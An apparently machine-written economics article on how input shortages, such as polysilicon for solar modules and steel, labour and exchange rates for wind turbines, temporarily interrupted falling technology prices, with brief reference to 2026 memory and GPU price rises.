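# Input shortages that temporarily stalled falling technology costs, and what they imply for AI scaling

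## How does a shortage of one input interrupt a falling price?

Some manufactured technologies become cheaper for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Hard disks, lithium-ion batteries and computer memory have similar records. But all four products became more expensive for a while when one input ran short: purified silicon for solar modules, factory capacity for disks, lithium for batteries, and chip-making capacity for memory. An input shortage is a period in which buyers want more of an input at the usual price than suppliers can deliver, so its price or waiting time rises. In each case, the finished product became more expensive even though its makers had lost no know-how and kept improving their factories.

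Anyone who forecasts AI progress now has to judge whether the recent rise in hardware prices is a short interruption to their fall or a new trend. In October 2025 buyers with contracts paid $8.70 for a common 16-gigabit memory chip. By the following September they paid $48, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) shows. The rent of Nvidia's B300, a graphics processing unit (GPU) used to run AI models, rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. By late November the rent had slipped to $7.19, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

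### The experience curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the cost of an airplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Economists call the regularity the experience curve, or Wright's law, and write it as

P = P0 · x^(−b)

where P is the price of one unit, x is cumulative production as a multiple of the starting amount, P0 is the price at the start and b is an exponent that researchers estimate from past data. Each doubling of x multiplies the price by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). Take b = 0.322, which gives a learning rate of 20%. A product that costs 100 at the start costs 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and 51 after three. (Some authors quote the remaining fraction, here 0.8, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as the progress ratio.) How fast the price falls in calendar time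 depends on how fast production grows: if cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% learning rate means about 7% a year.

Exponents differ widely between products. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) covers 51 products and reports exponents of 0.380 for solar modules, 0.680 for DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) and 0.071 for wind turbines, which correspond to learning rates of about 23%, 38% and 5%. Prices also scatter around their trends. Solar module prices fell by about 11% in an average year, with a typical yearly deviation of about 15%. If those deviations were independent and normally distributed, the price would rise in roughly one year out of five without any special cause, so a single year of rising prices is weak evidence of one. Three such years in a row would have about a one in a hundred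 chance.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning behind the experience curve, which is that production builds experience, experience leads to improvements, and improvements lower cost. This reasoning leaves out the price of the manufacturer's inputs. Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, pointed out that solar firms had never purified their own silicon. They bought it from refiners whose main customers made computer chips, and the solar firms' own experience did not affect its price. Some inputs also show no long-term price decline, such as coal, whose inflation-adjusted price Farmer and Lafond note has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. An experience curve fitted to a finished product therefore implicitly assumes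 that input prices will keep behaving as they did, and Nemet lists the model's inability to predict a break as one of its limitations.

### Why the input's price jumps

When demand for an input rises suddenly, suppliers can add little output at first. A plant that already runs day and night might produce a few per cent more. Anything beyond that needs a new plant or mine, and the lead time, from the decision to add supply until delivery, is often years. An analyst cited in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) expects the main new DRAM factories to start production only in 2028.

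Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, shows how little supply can grow at first when prices rise. In the third quarter of 2026 its makers took in around five times as much revenue as a year before but shipped only 14% more bits, according to Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.4 times as high, though some of that increase reflects a shift towards more expensive drives for data centres.

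Buyers also respond slowly. An engineer cannot replace an input in a finished design in a month. If the input is a small part of the product's cost, even a steep rise in its price hardly changes what the final customer pays, so the customer keeps buying. Some customers would lose more by waiting than by paying the higher price. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* repeats a remark from one buyer of AI servers who faced a higher bill than first agreed: "the compute is valuable to us, and we'll pay for it".

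Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded for a 1% change in price. Suppose buyers want 20% more of an input than before at the old price, and that elasticities are constant. The price must then rise by a factor of 1.2^(1/e), where e is the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand, both taken as positive. If each is 0.1 at first, e is 0.2 and the price rises to 2.5 times its old value. If new plants and new designs later bring e up to 1.5, the same extra demand raises the price only 13% above its old value. These elasticities are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. A modest shortfall can therefore cause a large price rise, and most of that rise can disappear without any fall in demand.

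How long that takes depends on the cause of the shortage, and there are three.

Demand for an input may grow faster than suppliers expected when they built their plants. They then sell more of the input than ever, at a higher price, and their profits rise sharply. The shortage eases when new plants open or demand weakens. The memory shortage of 2026 fits this description so far.

A sudden loss of capacity looks different in the data, because the quantity sold falls while the price rises. Floods in Thailand caused such a loss in hard-disk production in 2011, and a fire or an export ban can do the same. The industry already knows how to supply the old quantity at the old cost, so the shortage should last about as long as it takes to make repairs or find another supplier.

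The remaining cause is a lasting rise in the cost of extracting or making the input, from poorer ore, more expensive energy or stricter rules. Suppliers would now lose money at the old price, so they deliver less until the price rises, and their profits need not rise with it. New plants end the wait for the input, but they have the higher costs too, so only a cheaper process or a substitute brings back the old price.

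In the first months, all three causes look the same to a buyer, who faces a high price and a long wait. More than one can also occur at once. The quantity suppliers ship and their profit on each unit are the best early signs of which one is at work, although separating price from cost is difficult and needs its own discussion.

### From the input to the finished product

How much a more expensive input raises a product's price depends first on the input's cost share, its fraction of the product's total cost. That share depends on the input's price and its intensity, the physical amount used per unit of output. Nemet's model of solar modules separates the two. In 1975, silicon cost about $300 per kilogram and a module used about 30 grams per watt, or $9.00 of silicon per watt. By 2001 the figures were $25 and 18 grams, or $0.45. For each year, Nemet computed the effect of the price change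 at the previous year's intensity, and the effect of the intensity change at the previous year's price. Over the whole period, cheaper silicon reduced the cost per watt by $7.72, and using less of it reduced the cost by $0.98.

The same bookkeeping works in a shortage. Let s be the input's cost share at the start, m the factor by which its price changes, k the factor by which its intensity changes, and g the factor by which all other costs change. Then

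new cost / old cost = s·m·k + (1 − s)·g

Suppose a product costs 100, of which one input accounts for 20. The input's price triples, manufacturers use 10% less of it per unit, and all other costs fall 10%. The input now costs 20 × 3 × 0.9 = 54 and everything else costs 80 × 0.9 = 72, so the product costs 126. If the input's price had not changed, the product would have cost 18 + 72 = 90. The manufacturer has improved by exactly as much as in a normal period, but an observer who sees only the price would conclude that progress had reversed. The shortage accounts for all of the difference between 90 and 126, a premium of 40%. That is about four and a half years of progress for a product whose price normally falls 7% a year.

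If the input cost 5 rather than 20, the same tripling would leave the product's price at 99. The price would still fall slightly, and few people outside the industry would notice a shortage. In this example, the price would stay flat if the input made up about 5.6% of the original price.

Server prices show how the effect of a shortage depends on the input's share of the total cost. TechRadar, citing the Financial Times, reported that memory prices had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024. Servers built around GPUs had gone up by at least 20 to 30%, while ordinary servers, in which memory is a much larger part of the cost, had at least tripled in price. If nothing else had changed and sellers had passed on exactly the extra cost, memory would have made up about 5 to 8% of the original cost of the GPU servers and about half the original cost of the ordinary servers. These figures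 are rough, since the price rises may not cover the same months.

An input's share of the total cost also changes over time. In the worked example, the input goes from 20% of the cost to 43%, so another price rise of the same proportion would increase the total cost by a larger percentage than the first. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Ordinary progress also raises an input's share, though more slowly, when other costs fall and the input's does not. If the other costs in the example fell from 80 to 40 over some years and the input stayed at 20, its share would reach a third, and tripling its price would then raise the product's cost by 67% instead of 40%.

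Manufacturers can counter this by reducing intensity, the amount of the input used per unit of product. At the tripled price, a 10% saving of the input is worth 6 per unit of product, up from 2, so they have a strong reason to economise. But some cuts, such as putting less memory in a phone, lower the cost partly by making the product worse. When memory prices jumped early in 2026, electronics manufacturers put less memory into each device, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026).

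The formula gives costs, but the price the customer pays can lag behind them. Pass-through is the extent to which a higher input price appears in the price of the finished product. Sellers may accept thinner margins for a time, or widen them. The spot price, for immediate delivery, can also be far above the contract price, which buyer and seller have fixed in advance. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) that price caps in long-term agreements covered nearly half of DRAM purchases in late 2026. Such protection has limits, and TechRadar describes server makers who asked customers for as much as 45% more after signing.

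### When has a price recovered?

A price can "recover" from a shortage in three senses. In recovery of level, it returns to its last pre-shortage value. In recovery of rate, it again falls as fast as it did before the shortage. In recovery of path, it rejoins the trend projected from pre-shortage data. The invented series below illustrates the differences for a price that normally falls 10% a year, with a shortage in years 3 and 4.

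| Year | Projected price | Actual price | Actual / projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 95.0 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 100.0 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 90.0 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 81.0 | 1.52 |
| 7 | 47.8 | 72.9 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 1.52 |

The price resumes its normal rate of decline in year 5 and returns to its pre-shortage level in year 6, but it never returns to its projected path. From year 4 onwards, the product costs 52% more than it would have without the shortage, so its price stays four years behind the projection. To rejoin the projection by year 8, the price would have had to fall 19% a year after its peak, nearly twice its normal rate.

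In the worked example, the price recovers fully: once the input's price returns to its old value, the product costs 90, as it would have without the shortage. A permanent gap needs another cause. The input may settle at a higher price, other costs may have stopped falling during the shortage, or sellers may have kept wider margins.

The statistical evidence is less encouraging. Farmer and Lafond compared two models of how prices changed for 53 technologies. In one, the effect of each year's disturbance disappears and the price returns to its trend line. In the other, disturbances accumulate, so the price resumes its normal rate of fall from wherever the last disturbance left it. The second model forecast better on average, and Lafond and colleagues preferred the equivalent version for experience curves. The sensible starting guess is therefore that after a shortage, a price will fall at its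 old rate again but won't return to its old trend line. This is only a guess because the disturbances include recessions, redesigns and measurement errors as well as shortages, and most of the series are too short for a formal test to settle which model is right.

The projected price path is itself uncertain. Extending the earlier price trend over time assumes that production kept growing as before. If the shortage also slowed production, the experience curve projects a slower fall in price, and lower production explains part of the apparent gap between actual and projected prices. The projection also depends on the data used. Nemet fitted experience curves to the two most comprehensive surveys of solar module prices and got learning rates of 26% and 17%. With production growing 15% a year, modules would reach $0.30 per watt in 2039 on the first curve and in 2067 on the second. A price slightly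 above its projected path some years after a shortage is therefore weak evidence of lasting damage.

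## What did the polysilicon shortage do to solar module prices?

Between 2003 and March 2008, the spot price of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells and computer chips, rose from about $28 to $475 per kilogram. Solar modules, whose price had fallen in all but two years since 1975, stopped getting cheaper for about four years. Their price then fell by between two thirds and four fifths from 2007 to 2012. Module prices moved much less than the spot price of polysilicon, mainly because most polysilicon was sold under long-term contracts at far lower prices.

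### From surplus silicon to prepaid contracts

Until 1998 the solar industry was small enough to meet its needs with scrap silicon from chip makers. That supply first came under threat in 1996, when makers of chip wafers began to reuse more of their own scrap, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market*. The threat passed when a chip industry slump in 1998 and the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 left refiners with spare capacity they had built for chip customers. They used it to make a cheaper, less pure grade for solar cells.

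The surplus made it easy to overlook how much solar firms had come to depend on another industry's bad luck. In 1999 a study for the European Commission concluded that solar firms would face a feedstock crisis towards 2005. In May 2000 Hermann Scheer, a German member of parliament and president of the solar association Eurosolar, predicted that a lack of polysilicon would cause a worldwide shortage of modules. Refiners still did not expand, because they had lost money on their last round of new plants and wanted a firm commitment from solar customers first. The solar firms saw no reason to pay in advance for something they could buy cheaply on the spot market.

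On 1 January 2004, an amendment to Germany's renewable energy law sharply raised the feed-in tariff, the guaranteed price that owners of solar systems receive for their electricity. New installations more than quadrupled in Germany that year and grew by 90% worldwide, according to Bernreuter Research's *What is driving the roller-coaster ride of the polysilicon price* (2025). Demand for chip wafers grew by 23% at the same time. By December, the polysilicon spot price had almost doubled, to about $55.

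Module makers were not yet alarmed, because silicon accounted for a small share of a module's price. In 2003 they used 14 grams of silicon per watt, which at $28 per kilogram cost $0.39, or 12.6% of the wholesale price of a module. In 2004 the share rose only to 16.7%. Most of the industry assumed that refiners would build more plants, but Karl Hesse of the German refiner Wacker told a conference in April 2004 that a company unsure of its selling price would not find investors.

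A year later the spot price was $80, and solar firms began signing supply contracts. The contracts ran for 6 to 10 years and required payment in advance, according to EnergyTrend, a Taiwanese market research firm. Companies without enough cash sold shares to raise it. Suntech, a Chinese module maker, issued warrants to the American refiner MEMC, giving it the right to buy Suntech's stock at a fixed price.

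Prepayments also brought new companies into polysilicon refining. Sun & Wind Energy's *Full steam ahead* (2006) reports that SunPower, an American cell maker, paid in advance to help the South Korean chemical group DC Chemical build its first polysilicon plant. Hoku Scientific, a Hawaiian maker of fuel-cell parts, planned to finance a $250 million plant with loans and customers' prepayments.

Established polysilicon refiners needed 18 to 24 months to expand, and a new plant could easily take three years. In 2006 the remaining stocks ran low, chip makers took most of the additional output, and growth in solar installations slowed from 35% to 19%. Growth rose to 62% in 2007, when solar firms found more scrap, used less silicon per watt and sold more thin-film modules, which need no polysilicon. The shortage therefore slowed the spread of solar power for about a year but did not reverse it.

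### What buyers paid for silicon and for modules

The spot prices in the table below are Bernreuter Research's yearly averages. The contract prices come from the Prometheus Institute, a solar research group, as reported in *New Research Predicts End to Silicon Shortage* (Wang, 2008). The 2006 figure is calculated from a reported 42% rise in 2007, and the 2008 figure is a forecast from June of that year.

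Two series cover module prices. *Solar panel price trend* (Rosling, 2023) reproduces a research series in constant dollars. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2005-2015* gives the average value of module shipments in each year's dollars. The 2003 value comes from the same agency's *Solar Manufacturing Activities 2003*.

| Year | Silicon, spot ($/kg) | Silicon, average contract ($/kg) | Module, research series (2021 $/W) | Module, US shipments (nominal $/W) |
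|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 28 | – | 4.76 | 3.17 |
| 2004 | 45 | – | 4.11 | – |
| 2005 | 115 | – | 4.15 | 3.19 |
| 2006 | 250 | about 45 | 4.52 | 3.50 |
| 2007 | 330 | 64 | 4.56 | 3.37 |
| 2008 | 360 | 67 (forecast) | 4.15 | 3.49 |
| 2009 | 80 | – | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| 2010 | 60 | – | 2.15 | 1.96 |
| 2011 | 56 | – | 1.77 | 1.59 |
| 2012 | 22 | – | 0.95 | 1.15 |

The spot figures are imprecise. For 2007, EnergyTrend gives $200 and MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) gives $400. Estimates of the 2008 peak range from $475 to $500. Weekly prices first appeared online in 2009, so earlier figures depend on what traders and analysts happened to report.

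Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, with breaks after 2003 and after 2009, so the apparent 14% fall in 2004 may come from the change of source. Bernreuter Research reports that wholesale module prices rose that year, from $3.10 to $3.35 per watt. In the source used for 2004 to 2009, module prices rose 11% between 2004 and 2007.

Module prices rose only a tenth while silicon became more than ten times as expensive. In 2006 manufacturers used about 10 grams of silicon per watt, so each $100 increase in the price of a kilogram added $1 to the cost of a watt. At the peak spot price of $475 per kilogram, the silicon for one watt would have cost $4.75. Even at 8.5 grams per watt, which Sun & Wind Energy expected manufacturers to reach in 2008, it would have cost $4.04. The average American module sold for $3.49 per watt that year, so a company that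 bought all its silicon at the peak spot price would have lost money on every module.

At the contract price of $67 per kilogram, the same 8.5 grams cost $0.57. Module makers bought most of their silicon under contract, according to Solar Power Management, a trade magazine. Those with too little under contract bought on the spot market. One Dutch executive told Sun & Wind Energy in 2006 that the owners of new Chinese factories would pay excessive prices rather than leave them empty. Buyers who signed contracts late also paid more than those who signed early. New contracts in 2006 cost $50 to $80 when the average was about $45, and by the third quarter of 2008 the price for long-term contracts was just under $80, according to Lux Research's *Solar State of the Market Q3 2008* (2008).

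The average price across both kinds of purchase must lie between the contract and spot prices. According to MIT Technology Review, silicon made up as much as a third of a panel's cost. A third of $3.49 is $1.16 per watt, or about $137 per kilogram at 8.5 grams of silicon per watt. That is a generous upper estimate, since a panel normally costs less to make than it sells for, and it would mean that buyers got about a quarter of their silicon on the spot market. The average buyer in 2008 thus probably paid between $67 and $137 per kilogram, roughly two and a half to five times the 2003 spot price, while the seventeenfold price increase applied only to silicon bought on the spot market.

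Silicon bought under contract later became more expensive than silicon on the spot market. In June 2011 the spot price, then about $55, fell below the average contract price, and by the end of the year the leading refiners had to renegotiate their contracts. "The days of 45-dollar contracts are gone," the head of a Chinese refiner said in March 2012, when the spot price was $28, according to Sun & Wind Energy's *Year of transition* (2012).

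### New plants or weaker demand?

Bernreuter Research counts 11 polysilicon plants worldwide in 2004 and 61 in 2010, even though dozens of other projects failed. Most of the new capacity began to arrive in 2008, just as the financial crisis hit. The new capacity and the crisis both contributed to the fall in the spot price from $475 in March 2008 to between $55 and $60 in the second half of 2009.

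The timing suggests that the new plants started the fall in polysilicon prices. The spot price began to fall in May 2008, four months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In April, Trina Solar, a Chinese module maker, had cancelled its own polysilicon plant because it could get better supply contracts. In June, the Prometheus Institute forecast that the shortage would end later that year. By August, the spot price had fallen to about $375, a fifth below its peak.

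It then fell by more than half in four months, to $165 in December. New plants did not open fast enough to explain that alone. Two events in September cut demand. After Lehman's collapse, developers of large solar power stations struggled to borrow. At the end of the month, Spain's generous tariff expired, and new rules capped subsidised installations at 500 megawatts a year. Spain had installed 2.5 gigawatts in 2008, about 40% of the world total on Rosling's capacity figures. Before the tariff expired, developers' rush to meet the deadline had helped keep module prices high, according to *Snapshot of spot market for PV modules* (Photovoltaics International, 2008).

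The chip industry weakened as well. Wacker reported that its wafer subsidiary needed less polysilicon in the fourth quarter of 2008, so Wacker sold the remainder to solar firms. A fall in chip industry demand had also freed up polysilicon for solar buyers in 1998.

Shipments help separate the two causes. When weaker demand alone lowers a price, sellers normally ship less. But Solar Power Management's *SEMI see polysilicon growth*, citing a chip-industry association, reports that polysilicon shipments grew in every quarter of 2008, including by about 7% in the last. Supply must therefore have been expanding through the crash, although buyers with long contracts may have had to accept deliveries they no longer wanted.

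Forecasts give a rough idea of what would have happened without the crisis. The Prometheus Institute expected the average contract price to rise to $72 in 2009 and then ease to $58 by 2012. iSuppli, another research firm, expected supply to double in 2009 while demand grew by 34%, so it predicted a steep fall in the spot price, as Boughton reported. Neither forecast came close to the actual average spot price in 2012, which was $22. On both forecasts, though, the new plants would have ended the shortage anyway, since investors had committed to most of them years before. Without the crisis, the price would probably have fallen over a year or two instead of a few months.

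Solar installations kept growing, by 116% in 2008 and 25% in 2009, but the 2009 growth required module prices more than 30% lower. In September 2008, Photon Consulting had predicted that relatively modest price cuts would attract enough buyers to absorb the new supply, according to *Global Photovoltaic Market Trend Analysis* (2009). Buyers turned out to need a much larger cut.

### When module prices recovered

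The price returned to its pre-shortage level in 2009. American modules cost $3.17 per watt in 2003, $3.49 in 2008 and $2.79 in 2009. The research series gives the same year if the comparison starts in 2004, although 2008 misses by only 1%. (With 2003 as the starting point, the series never rises above its old level at all, but that comparison crosses the break between sources.)

The price of complete solar systems fell later than the price of modules. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that wholesale module prices fell by $1.30 per watt from 2007 to 2009, while the average installed cost of American systems was almost the same in 2009 as in 2008. In California's main incentive programme, system costs fell by about $1 per watt, but only in 2010.

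The rate of decline also recovered in 2009. In the decade to 2003 the research series fell by an average of 5.6% a year. It fell by 9% in 2008, but the American series rose that year, so the evidence is mixed. In 2009 the research series fell by 33% and the American series by 20%.

Prices took longer to return to the path they had followed before the shortage, and that return is harder to date. Earlier studies of solar modules found an average learning rate of about 20%, according to a review that Lafond and colleagues cite. The next table starts from the 2003 price, applies that learning rate to the actual growth of cumulative capacity in Rosling's data, and compares the result with the research series.

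| Year | Cumulative capacity (GW) | Projected price (2021 $/W) | Actual price (2021 $/W) | Actual / projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2.2 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 1.00 |
| 2005 | 4.5 | 3.78 | 4.15 | 1.10 |
| 2006 | 6.1 | 3.44 | 4.52 | 1.31 |
| 2007 | 8.5 | 3.09 | 4.56 | 1.47 |
| 2008 | 14.7 | 2.59 | 4.15 | 1.60 |
| 2009 | 22.8 | 2.25 | 2.78 | 1.23 |
| 2010 | 40.3 | 1.87 | 2.15 | 1.15 |
| 2011 | 72.2 | 1.55 | 1.77 | 1.14 |
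| 2012 | 101.6 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 2013 | 136.6 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

On this calculation, the price rejoined its path in 2012, about eight years after the shortage began and four years after the spot price peaked. Starting the calculation from 2004 gives the same year. The choice of learning rate matters more, since Nemet's two estimates, 17% and 26%, give 2010 and 2013 respectively.

The steep fall in 2012 also calls for caution because, according to Our World in Data's notes, the series follows the price of thin-film modules from 2010 until late 2013, and these do not represent the whole market. The American series fell by 28% in 2012, compared with 46% in the research series, and first dropped below its own projected line in 2013, or somewhat earlier after adjusting for inflation.

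The gap between actual module prices and the curve's projection was widest in 2008 because capacity grew by 73% that year, which should have cut prices sharply. More expensive silicon explains only part of the gap. In 2007 the gap equalled about a third of the module price. At 9 grams of silicon per watt, paying the average contract price of $64 per kilogram instead of $28 added about $0.32 per watt, a tenth of the American module price. Spot purchases explain some of the rest. The remainder suggests that profit margins widened somewhere in the supply chain or that other costs did not fall as the curve projects.

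Cheaper silicon also accounted for only part of the later fall in module prices. If manufacturers used 7.5 grams per watt in 2012, the figure Sun & Wind Energy had expected for 2010, and paid the average spot price of $22 per kilogram, silicon cost them about $0.17 per watt, between $0.40 and $1.00 less than in 2008. American module prices fell by $2.34 a watt over the same years, so on these assumptions silicon contributed between about a sixth and two fifths of the fall. Pillai's *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics* lists a cheaper principal raw material as one of four drivers of panel costs between 2005 and 2012, along with the growing presence of Chinese manufacturers, technological innovation and higher investment across the industry.

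*Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* finds that module prices in parts of 2012 and 2013 were significantly below its estimate of what manufacturers needed to charge to cover their long-run costs. But it also finds that production costs were falling even faster than a 20% learning rate implies. In 2015 a watt cost $0.63 in the research series, against $1.08 on the projected path, so the return to the path did not depend on the earlier sales at a loss.

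## Why did wind turbines get dearer from 2002 to 2008?

Wind turbine prices rose in the same years as solar module prices, and by much more. *Understanding Trends in Wind Turbine Prices Over the Past Decade* (Bolinger and Wiser, 2011) covers the prices of 81 American orders announced between 1997 and early 2011, totalling 23,850 megawatts. In 2010 dollars, turbines cost about $750 per kilowatt of capacity in 2000–2002 and about $1,500 in 2008. By 2011 the price had fallen by up to a third.

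From 1982 to 2004, the cost of American wind projects fell by 14.4% for each doubling of world wind capacity. Capacity doubled twice between 2002 and 2008, so on this experience curve project costs should have fallen by 27%, but they rose by more than 50%.

The largest single cause of the price increase was that turbines had become bigger, and the bigger turbines produced more electricity per kilowatt of capacity. Turbine makers also had a seller's market from 2005, but on Bolinger and Wiser's figures, scarcity and more expensive inputs account for only a third to a half of the increase.

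### Seven causes of the increase

Bolinger and Wiser estimated how much each of seven causes added to the price of a turbine per kilowatt, then compared the total with the prices buyers paid.

The figures for labour, warranties and profits came from the accounts of Vestas, a Danish manufacturer. Vestas supplied only 15% of the capacity installed in the United States from 2002 to 2010, against 45% for General Electric, but it made just wind turbines, so its accounts were the only ones with complete figures. Its staff costs rose as manufacturers rushed to meet demand, and its warranty costs rose because turbines kept breaking down. At Horns Reef, an offshore wind farm, all 80 transformers and generators needed replacing within two years.

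To estimate the effect of size, Bolinger and Wiser entered each year's average turbine dimensions into an engineering cost model and held material prices constant. From 2002 to 2008, the average new turbine's capacity grew from 0.88 to 1.67 megawatts, and its rotor diameter grew from 53 to 79 metres. A taller tower must also be wider and thicker, so a turbine's weight grows faster than its height, and the cost per kilowatt rises.

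The estimate for materials multiplies the weight of each one in a typical Vestas turbine by the change in its price. The turbine contained 96 kilograms of steel per kilowatt, and steel accounted for $65 of the $71 per kilowatt that materials had added to turbine prices by 2008. The energy used in manufacturing and transport added very little.

Exchange rates mattered more. The dollar lost 40% of its value against the euro between the start of 2002 and mid-2008, and imports made up 50% to 70% of the cost of American turbines. Bolinger and Wiser assumed that manufacturers passed on half of the currency loss.

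| Cause | Change 2002–2008 ($/kW) | Share of the increase | Change 2009–2010 ($/kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger turbines | +184 | 25% | +50 |
| Exchange rates | +136 | 18% | −15 |
| Labour | +91 | 12% | +12 |
| Raw materials | +71 | 9% | −31 |
| Manufacturers' profits | +59 | 8% | −78 |
| Warranties | +42 | 6% | −20 |
| Energy | +12 | 2% | −7 |
| Unexplained | about +155 | 21% | about −106 |
| Change in price | about +750 | 100% | about −195 |

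The seven causes explain about four fifths of the price rise to 2008. For each year through 2010, they explain 70 to 90% of the cumulative price change since 2002, according to the journal version, *Understanding wind turbine price trends in the U.S. over the past decade* (Bolinger and Wiser, 2012). But they explain less than half of the fall in prices during 2009 and 2010.

Prices after 2008 are also less certain. The sample has only ten orders from 2010 and early 2011, 14% of the capacity ordered, so Bolinger and Wiser added price quotes, which ranged from $900 to $1,400. The currency estimate depends heavily on how much of the exchange-rate loss manufacturers are assumed to have passed on to buyers. If they had passed on 80% instead of half, exchange rates would have added about $218 by 2008 and replaced turbine size as the largest cause.

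### How much of the increase was a shortage?

Bolinger and Wiser grouped the causes by whether the wind industry could influence them, which puts turbine size together with labour and profits. To test the shortage explanation, labour and profits should instead be grouped with raw materials and energy, because they tend to rise when turbines are scarce. Labour and profits added $150, and raw materials and energy added $83. The total of $233 is 31% of the increase, only somewhat more than the $184 from larger turbines.

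The shortage probably caused some of the unexplained $155 too. Component suppliers faced the same rush of orders as Vestas, but they published too little for Bolinger and Wiser to estimate their wages and profits. The gap between explained and actual prices opened in 2005, when the seller's market began, and grew until 2007. If the whole gap came from suppliers' wages and profits, the shortage and input prices together would account for $388, or about half of the increase.

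Other evidence suggests a lower share. Vestas's staff costs per kilowatt rose by another $51 in 2009, when buyers were already scarce, so a tight market may not explain all of the earlier increase. Industry-wide operating margins rose from −8% in 2004 to 6 or 7% in 2006 and 2007, so part of that rise was a return to normal profits. Coal and gas plants also became much more expensive in those years, which suggests that shared causes such as steel prices contributed, not only a lack of turbine factories.

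Most of the growth in turbine size came before the shortage. The average rotor grew by 22 metres between 2002 and 2005 and by less than 5 metres in the next three years. The seller's market began in 2005, when Congress extended the federal tax credit for wind power two years ahead for the first time. Earlier extensions had been short and often late, and manufacturers had built too few factories for the surge in orders that followed. By the time they caught up, the financial crisis had cut demand and left some of the new plants running well below capacity. Falling profits then lowered the price of turbines by $78 per kilowatt in two years, more than any other known cause, although larger turbines were still raising it.

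### Why dollars per kilowatt mislead

A turbine's capacity in kilowatts is the most it can produce at any moment, but its owner sells megawatt-hours. The capacity factor is the turbine's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A bigger rotor catches more wind and a taller tower reaches faster wind, so both raise the capacity factor. From 2002 to 2008, the area swept by the average rotor grew 19%, from 2.48 to 2.96 square metres per kilowatt, so a kilowatt of capacity bought in 2008 could generate more electricity at the same site than one bought in 2002.

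The next table compares an average 2002 turbine with an average 2008 turbine, which is priced first with only the extra cost of its size and then in full. Turbines make up 60 to 70% of a project's cost, so the example adds $400 per kilowatt for everything else. The 9% interest rate and the yearly running cost of $60 per kilowatt come from the US Department of Energy's *LBNL/NREL Analysis Predicts Record Low LCOE for Wind Energy in 2012-2013*. At that rate, the yearly payment over 20 years is about 11% of the project's cost. The capacity factors are assumptions, chosen so that output per kilowatt grows slightly less than rotor area.

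| | 2002 turbine | 2008 turbine, extra cost of size only | 2008 turbine, full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine ($/kW) | 750 | 934 | 1,500 |
| Rest of project ($/kW) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Yearly cost ($/kW) | 187 | 207 | 269 |
| Capacity factor | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Yearly output (MWh/kW) | 2.63 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $71 | $67 | $88 |

The larger design raises the turbine's price per kilowatt by 25% but lowers the cost of electricity by 5%. It would pay for itself at any capacity factor above 33.3%. An analyst who looked only at dollars per kilowatt would count this improvement as a cost increase.

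The price rise is smaller with the better unit, but the 2008 turbine at its full price still produces electricity for 24% more than the 2002 turbine. Of the $20 difference between the last two columns, the shortage and input prices account for about $8, or $14 if they also caused the unexplained part. Most of the rest comes from the weak dollar, which would not have affected a buyer paying in euros.

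Actual costs show the same pattern. *Land-Based Wind Market Report* (Wiser, Millstein and Hoen, 2024) estimates the levelised cost of American wind power, which is the total cost of a project, before subsidies, spread over its lifetime output. In 2023 dollars, it fell from over $100 per megawatt-hour in 1998–2000 to $73 in 2005, although turbine prices per kilowatt were already rising. It then climbed back to about $100 for projects completed between 2008 and 2011. Turbine prices explain only part of that increase, because developers were also moving to less windy sites, especially from 2009.

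### Did the increase begin in 2002 or 2004?

Some accounts date the break in wind costs to 2002 and others to 2004 because they refer to different prices, each with its own delay.

| Series | Dated by | Began to rise after | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine price per kW | order | 2002 | 2008 |
| Price in power contracts | contract signing | 2003 | 2009 |
| Project cost per kW | completion | about 2004 | 2009–2010 |
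| Levelised cost per MWh | completion | 2005 | 2008–2011 |

Bolinger and Wiser start from 2002 because turbine prices were lowest then. The 2004 date matches the last year of the 14.4% learning rate, which is for the cost of whole projects. Developers order turbines well before a project is complete, so higher prices for new orders show up later in the cost of completed projects. The levelised cost was the last to start rising because larger rotors at first offset the higher prices.

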